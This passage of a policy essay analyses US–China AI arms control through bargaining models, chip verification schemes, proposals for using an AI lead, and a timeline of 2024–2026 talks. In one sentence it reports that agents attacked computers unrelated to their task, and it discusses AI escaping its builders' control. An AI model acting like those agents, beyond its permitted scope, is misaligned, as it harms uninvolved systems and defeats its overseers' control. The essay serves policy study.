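These dates are sensitive to the assumptions behind them. If the leader needs two months to restart its programme, month 18.9 becomes month 10.9. Gan acknowledges that the values placed on survival and control are not based on evidence. With the risks from the paper's own simulation in place of the assumed ones, cooperation works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. The example also assumes that the follower has won a decisive advantage once it passes the paused leader, but in the simulation the leader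 would restart on schedule and still reach the highest level first.

The model gives a reason to doubt that parity always makes agreement easier. A follower that had as much compute as the leader but was six months behind would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, which is too fast for any agreement at the assumed cost. A lead gives the leader time to respond to cheating, so it can accept a pause with less monitoring.

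But a lead may also make the follower less satisfied with the agreement. In the main example, each country would get half of the control in a race. If the leader would get 60 per cent instead, the follower gains less from cooperating and has more reason to cheat, and the last date falls from month 18.9 to month 2.9. Gan does not link the size of the lead to this share, so we cannot tell from the model which effect is stronger.

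This model assumes that monitoring only uses resources, so it leaves out the transparency-security trade-off. It also takes the growth of compute as given. A cap on each country's total compute would slow the loss of response time, and Aarne and Petrie think that tracking the chip supply would be enough to verify such a cap. But a trailing state with fewer chips might reject a freeze at current levels, as the Soviet Union rejected the missile freeze proposed in 1964.

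### Should chips enforce the rules?

Aarne and Petrie compare two kinds of agreement. In the first, chips help states verify that others are following the rules, and states respond to violations by other means. In the second, the chips block forbidden jobs, and nobody can change the rules without digital signatures from all or most of the members.

Their model sets the value of keeping the agreement at 1 and assumes that cheating starts a race. A state that cheats first can expect

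*W*(1 − *d*)*p*

where *W* is the value of winning the race, *d* is the chance of a catastrophe and *p* is the cheat's chance of winning. Losing is worth nothing. If *W* is 1.5 and *d* is 10 per cent, cheating pays only when *p* is above 74 per cent. If *W* is 2, it pays above about 56 per cent.

With verification alone, the other side can respond soon after it discovers cheating, which keeps *p* close to one-half. But every member still has chips that can do forbidden work, so a single violation could set off a sudden race. Chips that enforce the rules make such a race less likely. But if one state finds a way around the restrictions, its rivals' chips will still be restricted, and *p* could be much higher. Aarne and Petrie think this possibility could make enforced rules unacceptable to many important states. The trailing state would have more reason to worry if the leader's AI was also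 better at finding flaws in chips and software.

Neither verification nor enforced rules clearly produces a more stable agreement. Verification seems better when states can detect cheating quickly but do not fully trust the chips. Enforced rules are better when states trust the chips more than they trust each other to show restraint after a violation.

The same formula suggests that the leader would be more hesitant to join. With *W* at 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe, *d*, at 10 per cent, a leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning can expect 1.08 from a race, slightly more than the 1 it would get from the agreement. A follower with a 20 per cent chance can expect only 0.27 from a race. The leader should join if it puts the risk of catastrophe above about 17 per cent, or if the follower offers it enough in return.

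In this model, a lead makes the leader reluctant to agree and the follower eager to, the reverse of what Holloway found in Stalin's case. But the model leaves out most of the reasons a follower might refuse, such as fear of inviting further demands or hope of catching up before it signs. It also treats defeat by a rival as no better than a catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie accept that this could understate the temptation to cheat.

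The leading and trailing states would probably want different guarantees. The leader would rather keep developing AI and promise not to use it to threaten other states. The follower may want a balance of power, for example through shared access to the best systems or a veto over new training. It has reason to press for this early, while it still has military and economic leverage.

Finke assumes that the United States is about seven months ahead of China and considers how the size of the lead would affect the conditions for relaxing an agreement's limits. If the lead were larger, the members could give more weight to whether the risk had fallen and less to whether a condition was easy to verify. This assumes that the leader cares most about reducing risk. A leader that cared more about staying ahead could use a vague condition to hold its rival back, so the follower would have good reason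 to insist on a clear one.

Finke also recommends that a state give four months' notice before withdrawing, in case a country outside the agreement starts to catch up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months.

### How AI differs from nuclear weapons

The history of nuclear verification gives some grounds for optimism. Baker finds that the strongest verification system for each main type of nuclear treaty had no known major failures. Weaker earlier systems did fail. Iraq, for example, nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections. All the strongest systems followed weaker ones, so Baker recommends starting with a limited system for AI chips that states can expand later.

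*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests that checks on exported chips could serve as a trial for later agreements. But the leading state would be imposing those checks on its customers, and a trailing state might come to see verification as a way to restrict its development. That would make it harder to agree on mutual checks later.

Governments owned the missiles that inspectors counted under the INF and START treaties, but private companies develop most frontier AI. A company may fear that inspectors will help a competitor, even if its government has nothing to hide. West German officials had a similar worry about nuclear inspectors, but the concern is more serious for AI because the same code and weights can be both a company's main product and a source of military power.

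Software is also so easy to copy that nobody can prove the last copy of a system's weights is gone, whereas an inspector can watch workers destroy a missile. AISI notes that once a developer has released the weights, others can copy and share them, and the developer cannot withdraw them. Theft has much the same effect, and Aarne and Petrie warn that a thief might need to compromise only one device to extract a powerful system. An inspector who copies a set of weights gives his government the whole system, which he could not do by photographing a missile. A leader could therefore lose its advantage through a single leak.

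The superpowers could accept limits more easily once each had enough nuclear weapons to retaliate after an attack. AI may have no comparable level at which more capability stops helping, because better systems can help researchers build still better ones. In Gan's full-speed scenario, the first half of the capability scale takes about 15 months and the second half about three, so a follower that was six months behind when the leader finished would be less than halfway along.

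A small difference in time could become a large difference in power, so equal limits may reassure the two sides less than they did in the 1970s. A cap on training compute would also loosen as developers learned to do more with the same chips. The two states would have to renegotiate it repeatedly, perhaps with a different lead each time.

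## Proposals since 2023 for using an AI lead in negotiation

Writers on AI policy have proposed four ways to deal with an AI lead in negotiations. A leading state could keep its lead and use it to bargain, seek an agreement before the lead becomes decisive, accept that rivals will threaten to sabotage any bid for dominance, or trade access to AI's benefits for restraint. Most of these writers treat the United States as the leader and China as the trailing state.

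Nobody has tested any of the four proposals on a rival, and all of them are based partly on nuclear history. Most predictions about how a trailing state would respond are therefore arguments by analogy.

### Keeping the lead and bargaining from it

In his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed that a coalition of democracies use AI to gain "robust military superiority" (the stick) and offer a share of AI's benefits (the carrot) to countries that supported the coalition. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* describes the benefits as an inducement for autocracies to stop competing, after which the democracies would use AI to defeat the autocracies' censorship.

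Two years later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave the lead a different purpose and argued that companies must improve their systems more slowly. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers unrelated to their task. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it well.

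The democracies can slow down only if China is not about to overtake them. Amodei therefore wanted their lead to be "as large as possible", to give them "breathing room", according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*. He would withhold advanced chips from China and stop Chinese companies from training their systems on the output of American ones. Anthropic's essay on AI leadership in 2028 argues that democracies already have a substantial lead in compute and mainly need to avoid squandering it.

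Amodei also wants to negotiate with China. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes his four levels of possible agreement, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. The third is a speed limit on self-improving AI, which he models on SALT. He has little hope of a full pause. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", and wants to work with China on safety while keeping the export controls.

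A large American AI lead would probably make China careful about open war, as American nuclear weapons already do, but it might not make China careful in other ways. Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba partly because the Soviet Union was behind, and a government that expected to fall permanently behind in AI would have a similar reason to take risks. China can also retaliate without force. According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, it can restrict the rare earths that go into guided missiles, and American data centres rely on many Chinese components.

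The lead seems more likely to reduce China's willingness to compromise. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the September proposal an attempt to preserve American "monopolistic hegemony". A newspaper's rhetoric does not show what China's leaders would refuse in private. But they would have good reason to suspect both inspectors and gifts if the other side had said it hoped to democratise their country. Soviet leaders had a similar reason to suspect the Baruch Plan.

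A promise to use the lead with restraint would not help much. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager 2024) lists lasting dominance by one country as one of four possible outcomes. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that the United States could have chosen this when it alone had the atomic bomb, and they see no reason to expect the same restraint from whoever builds transformative AI. A trailing state could reason the same way, and would then worry about a commitment problem, whether the leader would keep its promise, as well as about its own reputation.

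The strongest objection is that Amodei's plan puts China under time pressure but gives it no new reason to stop. The New Indian Express cites a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that models a race between two players. In one of its four situations, the leader pauses and the laggard rushes to catch up. That situation ends when the laggard comes to expect more harm from a catastrophe, but cutting the laggard's chip supply does not end it. If this is right, sharing evidence about accidents would do more to bring about an agreement than export controls would, and the controls might make China doubt the evidence.

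Amodei can reply that his first two steps, placing outside evaluators inside companies and coordinating among democracies, do not need China's consent. Gan's model also partly supports him, because a lead gives the leader more time to respond to cheating. But the best open systems, most of them Chinese, trailed by about four to seven months in the summer of 2026, which is too short a lead to cover a pause of a year or two. Secrecy may not extend the lead much. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports Toby Ord's argument that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, where scientists designed the first atomic bombs, the key ideas would leak and rivals would stay close behind.

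Others reject the aim itself. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Tegmark argues that the strategy is against American security interests, regardless of one's view of China. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop, but asks why it should expect to control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all other kinds of strength. Amodei wants to slow down because he shares much of this worry.

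His strategy makes most sense as a way for the leading state to slow down without an agreement. It could produce an agreement only if the trailing state responded to pressure better than Stalin did.

### Agreeing before anyone is decisively ahead

Supporters of an early treaty want to limit AI while neither side knows who would win the race. They include the governance researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants governments to halt the most dangerous AI development by international agreement. Scher and Thiergart were at MIRI when they wrote the work on verification discussed earlier.

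Aarne and Petrie's model shows why timing could matter. In the earlier example, a leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning slightly preferred a race to an agreement. If the leader's chance is 60 per cent and the other assumptions are the same, racing is worth 0.81 to the leader and 0.54 to its rival. The agreement is worth 1 to each side, so both prefer it.

Emery-Xu and colleagues describe two forms an early agreement could take. States or an international body could supervise AI development in every country, or one organisation could control the most advanced AI, as the Acheson–Lilienthal report proposed for atomic energy in 1946. The researchers think the second would require states to give up some sovereignty but would need less invasive monitoring, presumably because an inspector who found a forbidden data centre would not have to work out what its owner was using it for. The same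 would have been true of uranium mines under the 1946 plan.

A treaty signed before anyone had a lead would avoid both parts of the dual effect. A lead already exists, so supporters can now hope at most for a treaty before it becomes decisive. The trailing state would still have something to offer, and could present the treaty as a bargain between near equals. But it might also refuse to sign because it expected to win. If each side puts its own chance of winning at 80 per cent, both will prefer to race, much as two states that disagree about the odds of a war may fail to reach a settlement.

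Close competition may not make either side more careful. In a model by Stafford and colleagues, summarised by Hatz, closely matched competitors are especially dangerous. Spending on safety can also raise the overall risk in the model, because it encourages developers to release less mature systems sooner.

Inspection is another obstacle. Emery-Xu and colleagues observe that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) mostly monitors regional powers, and that great powers have not accepted equally invasive monitoring. The INF and START inspections are a partial counterexample, because those inspectors visited listed military sites but did not supervise a whole industry.

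They also raise the most serious objection to the strategy, that there is no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology they couldn't readily replace. In 1972 both superpowers could give up most missile defences because their offensive missiles still protected them. The 1963 test ban still let them test underground. A state that stopped developing frontier AI might have no comparable substitute.

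A supporter can answer that AI gives governments a new reason for restraint. Leaders have less to gain from winning if they believe that AI might escape the control of the country that built it, a risk that nuclear bombs did not pose. This is a good reply if governments believe this, but we cannot learn from the historical record whether they do. Emery-Xu and colleagues think it is too soon to say whether non-proliferation, verified limits or an international monopoly is the most feasible.

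Timing may also work against an early treaty. Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz cites, argue that a plan that locks in one country's advantage will look unfair to its rivals, as the Baruch Plan did. They think the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other, and they expect no similar agreement on AI until the major powers agree on what a stable balance would be. The comparison is limited because that treaty mainly restricted countries other than the superpowers, but it suggests that rivals may not yet want an agreement when they are best able to reach one.

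### Relying on threats of sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed the third strategy in 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* adapts mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither nuclear power will attack if the other can destroy it in return. As Hatz explains their version, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", each state's AI infrastructure is open to attack by its rivals. A state would therefore not try to dominate the others with superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence, because it could expect them to disable its project.

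The three men do not ask the leader to give up its lead. They also want the United States to become more competitive and to keep dangerous AI away from rogue actors.

This strategy requires the trailing state to be less careful about force, or at least to seem so. The earlier bargaining example shows when a rival might go to war. Suppose the rival has an even chance of winning today, which makes war worth 40 a year to it, but expects the leader to become certain of victory. After that, the rival could get at most 10 a year. If the change was less than about four years away, the rival would do better to fight now, even if the leader offered it the whole 100 every year until then. A rival with only a one-in-five chance today can expect just 10 a year from war, so the leader could always offer it enough to prevent one.

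On these numbers, a small lead that is about to become decisive is more dangerous than a large one. But a weaker rival might still try sabotage, because it would lose less by it than by going to war.

The threat of sabotage could make the trailing state more willing to accept limits, because it would have something to trade. Both sides could promise not to attack each other's data centres in return for limits on what they did there. Each would also want some inspection of the other, since a state needs to know how far its rival has got before deciding whether to act. But inspectors would need a list of data centres, which saboteurs could use to choose targets.

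The main weakness of the analogy with nuclear deterrence is that nobody can say exactly when an AI project has become a bid for dominance, whereas a nuclear attack is unmistakable. A rival might attack on a false alarm, or wait until the leader had moved or protected its systems. It would also be attacking a nuclear-armed country.

A supporter can reply that the threat does not have to be certain. A leader who sees a fair chance of losing an enormously expensive project has some reason to hold back and to reassure its rivals about what it is building. But the leader could also use deterrence to protect the project. Baum and colleagues, in another work that Hatz reviews, suggest that threats to retaliate for attacks on essential AI infrastructure could let rival AI powers coexist fairly peacefully. If those threats worked, the trailing state would not dare to sabotage a bid for dominance,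 and the strategy would fail.

### Offering benefits in return for restraint

Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024) takes its name from Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology. According to Hatz, member countries would commit to regulating frontier AI at home to reduce its risks, sharing its benefits widely, and jointly denying essential inputs such as advanced chips to countries that stayed out.

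Emery-Xu and colleagues favour a similar arrangement, which they call "NPT+", as a foundation. States would stop dangerous AI from spreading and agree on how states that had it could use it. They chose it because it is the only multilateral approach to powerful military technologies with a strong precedent, though they warn that it may work less well for AI. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, add that international bodies already reward membership. The IAEA helps its members with nuclear energy, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons supports peaceful chemistry.

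The offer could attract a country with no prospect of building frontier AI. The country would give up little, get chips or services it could not make itself, and have a reason to avoid a conflict that would cut off that supply. Many such countries might also accept inspectors, as most countries did under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

China is a harder case because it expects to catch up. The Trump administration has been open to selling it Nvidia's H200 chips, but Beijing has avoided them to develop its own industry, according to NDTV. This is some of the only direct evidence of how a trailing state responds to such an offer. It is discouraging but not conclusive, since Washington was selling the chips and did not ask for restraint or inspections in return. Still, a government that avoids relying on its rival's chips without such conditions is unlikely to find them more attractive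 if it must also accept inspections.

Restricting inputs could also push a country that stays out towards theft, smuggling or retaliation. A club run by the technologically advanced states may deepen the division between them and other countries, a complaint many have made about the nuclear treaty.

The best objection is that the leader can withdraw the benefits later. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran limited its programme and admitted inspectors in exchange for sanctions relief, but the United States left the agreement in 2018 and reimposed the sanctions. Wasil and colleagues recount that Iran at first kept to the terms, then gradually stopped complying as the sanctions tightened. A trailing state that remembered this would place less value on any benefit that depended on the leader's continued goodwill.

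The leader could instead offer benefits that it cannot withdraw, such as chips already delivered or help in building a factory. That would answer the objection, but the leader could no longer use those benefits to punish cheating, and the chips would help a rival that later left the agreement. A mixture might work, with some permanent benefits at the start and others that continue only while both sides comply.

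### How much nuclear history can show

Critics say AI differs too much from nuclear weapons for the comparison to guide policy. Hatz lists their reasons: AI is a general-purpose technology used throughout the economy, it is digital and hard to detect, private companies do much of the research, people disagree about the risks, and development is fast and unpredictable. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that a cyber weapon may no longer work once a rival knows about it, whereas the shells in a magazine are just as useful after inspectors count them.

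After reviewing 43 works that draw on nuclear history, Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ. It can supply concepts, help people avoid approaches that are likely to fail, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Governments seriously considered one such proposal in the 1940s, which was to give up national control of atomic weapons.

This is a fair defence of using nuclear history for ideas and warnings, but it does not justify predicting that China will behave as the Soviet Union did. Hatz also selected works that set out to draw lessons from the nuclear case, so their number is weak evidence that the lessons are good.

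Falcucci's letter to a newspaper, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, recommends that the two countries talk less about the Chinese threat and more about what both stand to lose, as the superpowers did in SALT. The advice is sensible, but the situations differ because each superpower could see the weapons that made it vulnerable, while the danger of losing control of AI is still disputed.

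### Terms that a trailing state might accept

**Equal ceilings.** Setting the same ceiling for both sides would remove China's objection to limits that would keep it behind. The Soviet Union rejected a freeze when it was behind and later accepted limits near equality. The table shows the effect of several rules if the leader has 100 units of compute and the follower has 20.

| Rule | Leader | Follower |
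|---|---|---|
| Freeze on total compute | 100 | 20 |
| Equal ceiling of 100 | 100 | Up to 100 |
| Equal ceiling of 50 | 50 | Up to 50 |
| Same limit on any single training run, none on total compute | No cut, but no very large runs | Can keep growing, but no very large runs |

The closest precedent is the Vladivostok agreement of 1974, whose equal limits left Soviet forces room to grow and did little to slow the competition. It is also an imperfect precedent, because the Soviet Union already had more launchers than the United States.

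For AI, a high ceiling best answers the trailing state's complaint, but it could make the leader less secure. In Gan's model, a follower with as much compute as the leader catches up much faster, which leaves the leader less time to respond to cheating. Applying the same limit to every training run may be an easier compromise, because it treats both sides alike and does not require the leader to scrap chips, though the leader could still use its larger supply to run more copies of its systems.

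The INF Treaty is the best precedent for simultaneous steps, since the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed missiles over the same period. But both had missiles to destroy, whereas a leading and a trailing state in AI would more often have to exchange different things, such as the leading state's chips for access to the trailing state's data centres.

The leader and the follower could divide the exchange into small parts. For example, the leader could release 100,000 chips in ten batches, with the follower opening another site to monitors before each one. If either side failed to reciprocate, the other would lose no more than one instalment. Powell's work on shifts in power also supports small steps. But the follower would keep every chip it had received and the leader would keep whatever it had learned, so either could stop once it had what it most wanted.

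There are better precedents for checks that reveal little. Satellites verified the SALT limits, the 1963 test ban covered only tests that each side could detect from outside, and START inspectors counted warheads that stayed under covers. The New Indian Express points out that the comparison with SALT fails because a satellite can count missile silos, but no instrument can measure from outside how fast an AI system is improving its successor.

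The lesson of the test ban is that a treaty should restrict things the other side can observe. For AI, those are large data centres and the supply of chips, which leaves out much of what Amodei wants a speed limit to cover. The leading country may also be the one that objects to closer checks. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected a proposed method of verifying the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared exposing proprietary information.

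**Safety agreements without capability limits.** The leading and trailing states could agree to exchange information about accidents, or to stop their systems from helping anyone make biological weapons, without limiting how capable those systems become. Such terms would not preserve anyone's lead, so the trailing state would have less reason to refuse them. Rivals can settle one question while still competing over another, as they did after Gorbachev stopped linking talks on missiles in Europe to missile defence.

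The United States has also tried to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Jeffrey Ding's study of these efforts, which Hatz summarises, found that simple safety measures are easier to share than complex ones. Helping a rival with a complex measure requires close technical work and much trust, because each side may expose sensitive information. AI companies would face the same problem if a method for controlling an AI system also revealed how to build a better one.

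## 2023–November 2026: American and Chinese talks on AI

By the end of November 2026 the United States and China had agreed to keep talking about AI and to set up a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. According to American officials, they had also agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. They had not agreed to limit any AI system, chip or data centre.

| Date | Occasion | What the two governments agreed | Was it in writing? |
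|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Officials met in Geneva | Nothing specific | Each side published its own summary |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi met in Lima | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Yes |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi met in Beijing | To hold government talks on AI | China announced it, but the White House fact sheet left it out |
| September 2026 | Trump and Xi met in Washington | An AI dialogue, another exchange in November, and a channel for AI incidents | Yes |
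| November 2026 | Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen | More cooperation on AI, and according to American officials also human involvement in major military decisions and "joint guardrails" | Only the general promise to cooperate |

None of the published outcomes provides for declarations, tests or inspections, so the talks are better evidence of whether a leading and a trailing state will discuss AI than of whether either would let the other check its conduct.

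### From Geneva to Beijing

In November 2023 the American and Chinese governments recognised that they needed formal talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. *Talks open window for cooperation* (Xu and Yang, 2024) reports that both sides called the meeting "constructive". Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that it produced no joint statement, project or rules. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) says that the Geneva talks stalled, and recommends that future delegations pair senior officials with technical experts.

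Presidents Biden and Xi went a little further in Lima in November 2024 by affirming that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side probably gave up anything by agreeing to this, since neither had said it wanted to give that decision to a machine. Their statement also did not settle how much AI each country could use in the systems that warn of an attack or carry orders. The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing (CISS) considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and wants the two countries to agree on red lines. Checking compliance would be very hard, because inspectors would have to examine some of the most secret equipment either country has.

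Some Chinese experts wanted to revive the official talks before Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. *China US launch AI dialogue*, from the newsletter aisafetychina, reports that Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for this at Davos in January, and that the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks in February. Their views make it harder to argue that China took up the subject only under American pressure, although they are not official policy.

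Relations were otherwise poor. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, who advises Trump on science, wrote a memo shortly before the visit alleging that Chinese organisations were trying to steal American companies' most advanced AI on an industrial scale.

On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the summit covers aircraft, soybeans and beef but not AI. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two sides would use the talks to look for ways to keep powerful AI systems away from non-state actors, Semafor reports. He also called the United States "the undisputed leader in the world" in AI.

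### The Washington agreement

Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. In the days before, American and Chinese officials, led by Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, discussed AI during trade consultations, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News.

AI is one of the eight points in the Chinese text of the results, published in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The two countries would set up an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", hold the next exchange in November, and establish a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House fact sheet, as quoted in AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), has nearly the same terms but calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it.

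China may have given some ground on the form of the talks. At a foreign ministry briefing on 28 September, a reporter said that Beijing had always wanted broad international rules on AI, including ethical guidelines, while Washington wanted narrower ones on safety and warnings. The reporter added that the new arrangement looked more like the American idea. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, answered that the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing AI, and that China was also willing to keep talking to the United States, according to Sputnik's Chinese service. By contrast, Stalin's government let a 1945 meeting in London collapse over procedure.

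However, a narrow dialogue doesn't require China to give anything up. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said after the visit that a fair relationship meant "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage", according to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). He was describing relations in general, but a government that plans to stay ahead in AI could hardly accept his definition.

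### November 2026

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations on 10 November. According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), he said the dialogue was meant to protect both countries from the risks of AI and prevent misunderstandings. He said the channel would let each country promptly warn the other about serious incidents, and he expected them to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release".

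The exchange of testing methods is the part of this plan closest to verification. If both countries used the same tests, they could later agree on a limit and measure it the same way. But Bessent did not propose letting either country run the tests on the other's systems.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the same day as their three-way meeting with Putin. Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

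American officials described more than this. The next day, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Trump announced he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails" but gave no details.

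No written statement from the talks mentions the military understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Until Beijing confirms it, the understanding is best treated as an American description of a conversation. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained what counts as a major action, how much human involvement is enough, or how anyone would monitor compliance. Even if both sides intend to honor the understanding, an outsider could not tell whether an officer had weighed a machine's recommendation or simply approved it.

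It is unclear whether the AI exchange planned for November took place. United Daily News reported that the two governments had confirmed it for the 27th and were preparing it through their trade channel. Some analysts had expected it to happen during the Shenzhen summit, so the presidents' conversation on the 19th may have been intended as the exchange. But the presidents covered trade, Taiwan and AI in about an hour, which was too short to compare testing methods in any depth.

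### The chip rule of 16 November

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. Chinese companies that cannot buy the best American chips can rent time on them in data centres abroad, which the rule was meant to curtail. The most advanced chip China can still buy under licence is Nvidia's H200, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

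China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected. The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the two sides could not resolve the matter, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. On the day of the rule, a reporter asked foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning about an agreement on AI supply chains between the United States and nine other countries. She replied that AI belonged to all humanity and that countries should not form closed and exclusive circles, according to China News Service.

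China did not cancel the Shenzhen meeting or withdraw from the AI dialogue, although it had earlier declined a second round of nuclear talks because of American arms transfers to Taiwan. One explanation is that the nuclear talks could have led to demands on China's arsenal, while the AI dialogue has so far required little of China. Another is that Beijing had other reasons to stay on good terms with Trump. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero told The Straits Times that China needed to stop the "spiral" of export controls, and that divisions within the American government gave Xi a reason to protect his relationship with Trump. The trade truce between the two countries also runs only until 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

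If Garcia Herrero is right, the controls gave China a reason to keep talking, which supports the case for bargaining from a lead. But China wanted the talks to bring relief from the controls, and its willingness to seek that relief is little evidence of what it would concede on AI safety.

Specialists disagree about how to handle export controls in the talks. Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy, argues that publicly blaming Chinese progress on theft and loopholes will make technical safety talks harder. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks Washington should consider loosening controls in return for an AI safety pact. Both arguments appear in Domino Theory's *How chip export controls might factor into the U.S.-China AI safety dialogue*. MacCarthy and Schonander would limit the talks to shared technical risks, such as cyberattacks, and leave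 out export controls.

Their advice suits a dialogue that only exchanges information. It would not be enough for a treaty limiting compute, because China would be accepting a ceiling while the United States worked to keep it below that ceiling. Mallaby's trade would give China something for its restraint, but the American government shows little interest in it. After Shenzhen, Trump said he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would accept selling none. The United States cannot bargain with its chip controls if it does not intend to lift them.

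The controls may also make verification harder later. Scher and Thiergart's plan for tracking chips relies on a supply chain narrow enough to monitor. Trump acknowledged that if Americans will not sell chips to China, "they'll make them themselves". Bessent thought the Chinese chip industry was probably many years behind. If it catches up, inspectors will need access to Chinese factories to count the country's chips. American sales records might once have provided much of that count.

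On the other hand, the controls slow the growth of Chinese compute, and in Gan's model a follower with less compute takes longer to overtake a leader that has paused. A government that expects to sign an agreement soon has some reason to preserve that delay. But the US government has not presented the controls as preparation for an agreement.

### Who is resisting limits?

Chris McGuire, a former American security official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the modest results of September may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. VOA reports his argument that the United States leads in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. He still sees some value in dialogue for helping both governments understand the risks and build confidence.

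McGuire's argument fits the earlier calculation about waiting, because the September agreement lets China keep building. It explains the absence of limits better than why the talks were modest in other ways, since expecting to catch up is not a reason to refuse a definition of "incident", for example.

Liu Chong, of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state research institute in Beijing, has proposed that the United States and China agree on shared terms for AI risks without sharing core technology. This would suit a follower that wanted to cooperate without exposing itself, but it would suit the leader equally well. Shared terms would make talks clearer but would not give either side a way to check what the other told it.

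Nobody has tested McGuire's argument by offering China an equal or generous limit on AI, because the American government does not want one either. At the summit in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. He told Fox News afterwards that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if they would destroy trillions of dollars of value. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, also quotes him as saying that "whoever wins SI wins", a belief that would make it hard for a president to accept a limit that lets a rival catch up.

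Bessent said the race and the agreement on military decisions were "two very different" matters, and that the United States "must stay ahead" because its own laboratories are the best defence against dangerous Chinese systems. Staying ahead is compatible with a rule about who gives orders in war, because such a rule does not restrict how capable either side's systems become. A limit on capability would conflict with that aim, since on his account any American restraint would weaken the defence.

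Beijing has been more favourable than Washington to international rules on AI but no keener to slow down. It wants the United Nations to lead, and on 13 November Wang Yi called for more dialogue on AI while opposing the excessive use of security as a reason for restrictions, according to VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026). The state press attacked Amodei's proposal to pace development. Before the Washington summit, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and claimed that China did too. Beijing has an interest in rules that restrain the leader, and Washington has an interest in avoiding them, so neither position is good evidence of how much either government fears AI.

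A lead can also make the leading state more willing to talk. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that Trump's confidence in the American lead "gives him more leeway" to approve discussions. But Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Confidence in a lead may also make a treaty seem unnecessary, as it did to many American officials in 1946.

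So far, the stubbornness that Holloway found in Stalin is hard to see in China's conduct on AI. China has kept talking under pressure and accepted a format close to the American one. But Stalin was refusing concessions in Europe and Asia, and nobody has asked Xi for a comparable concession on AI.

### Incidents or the gap?

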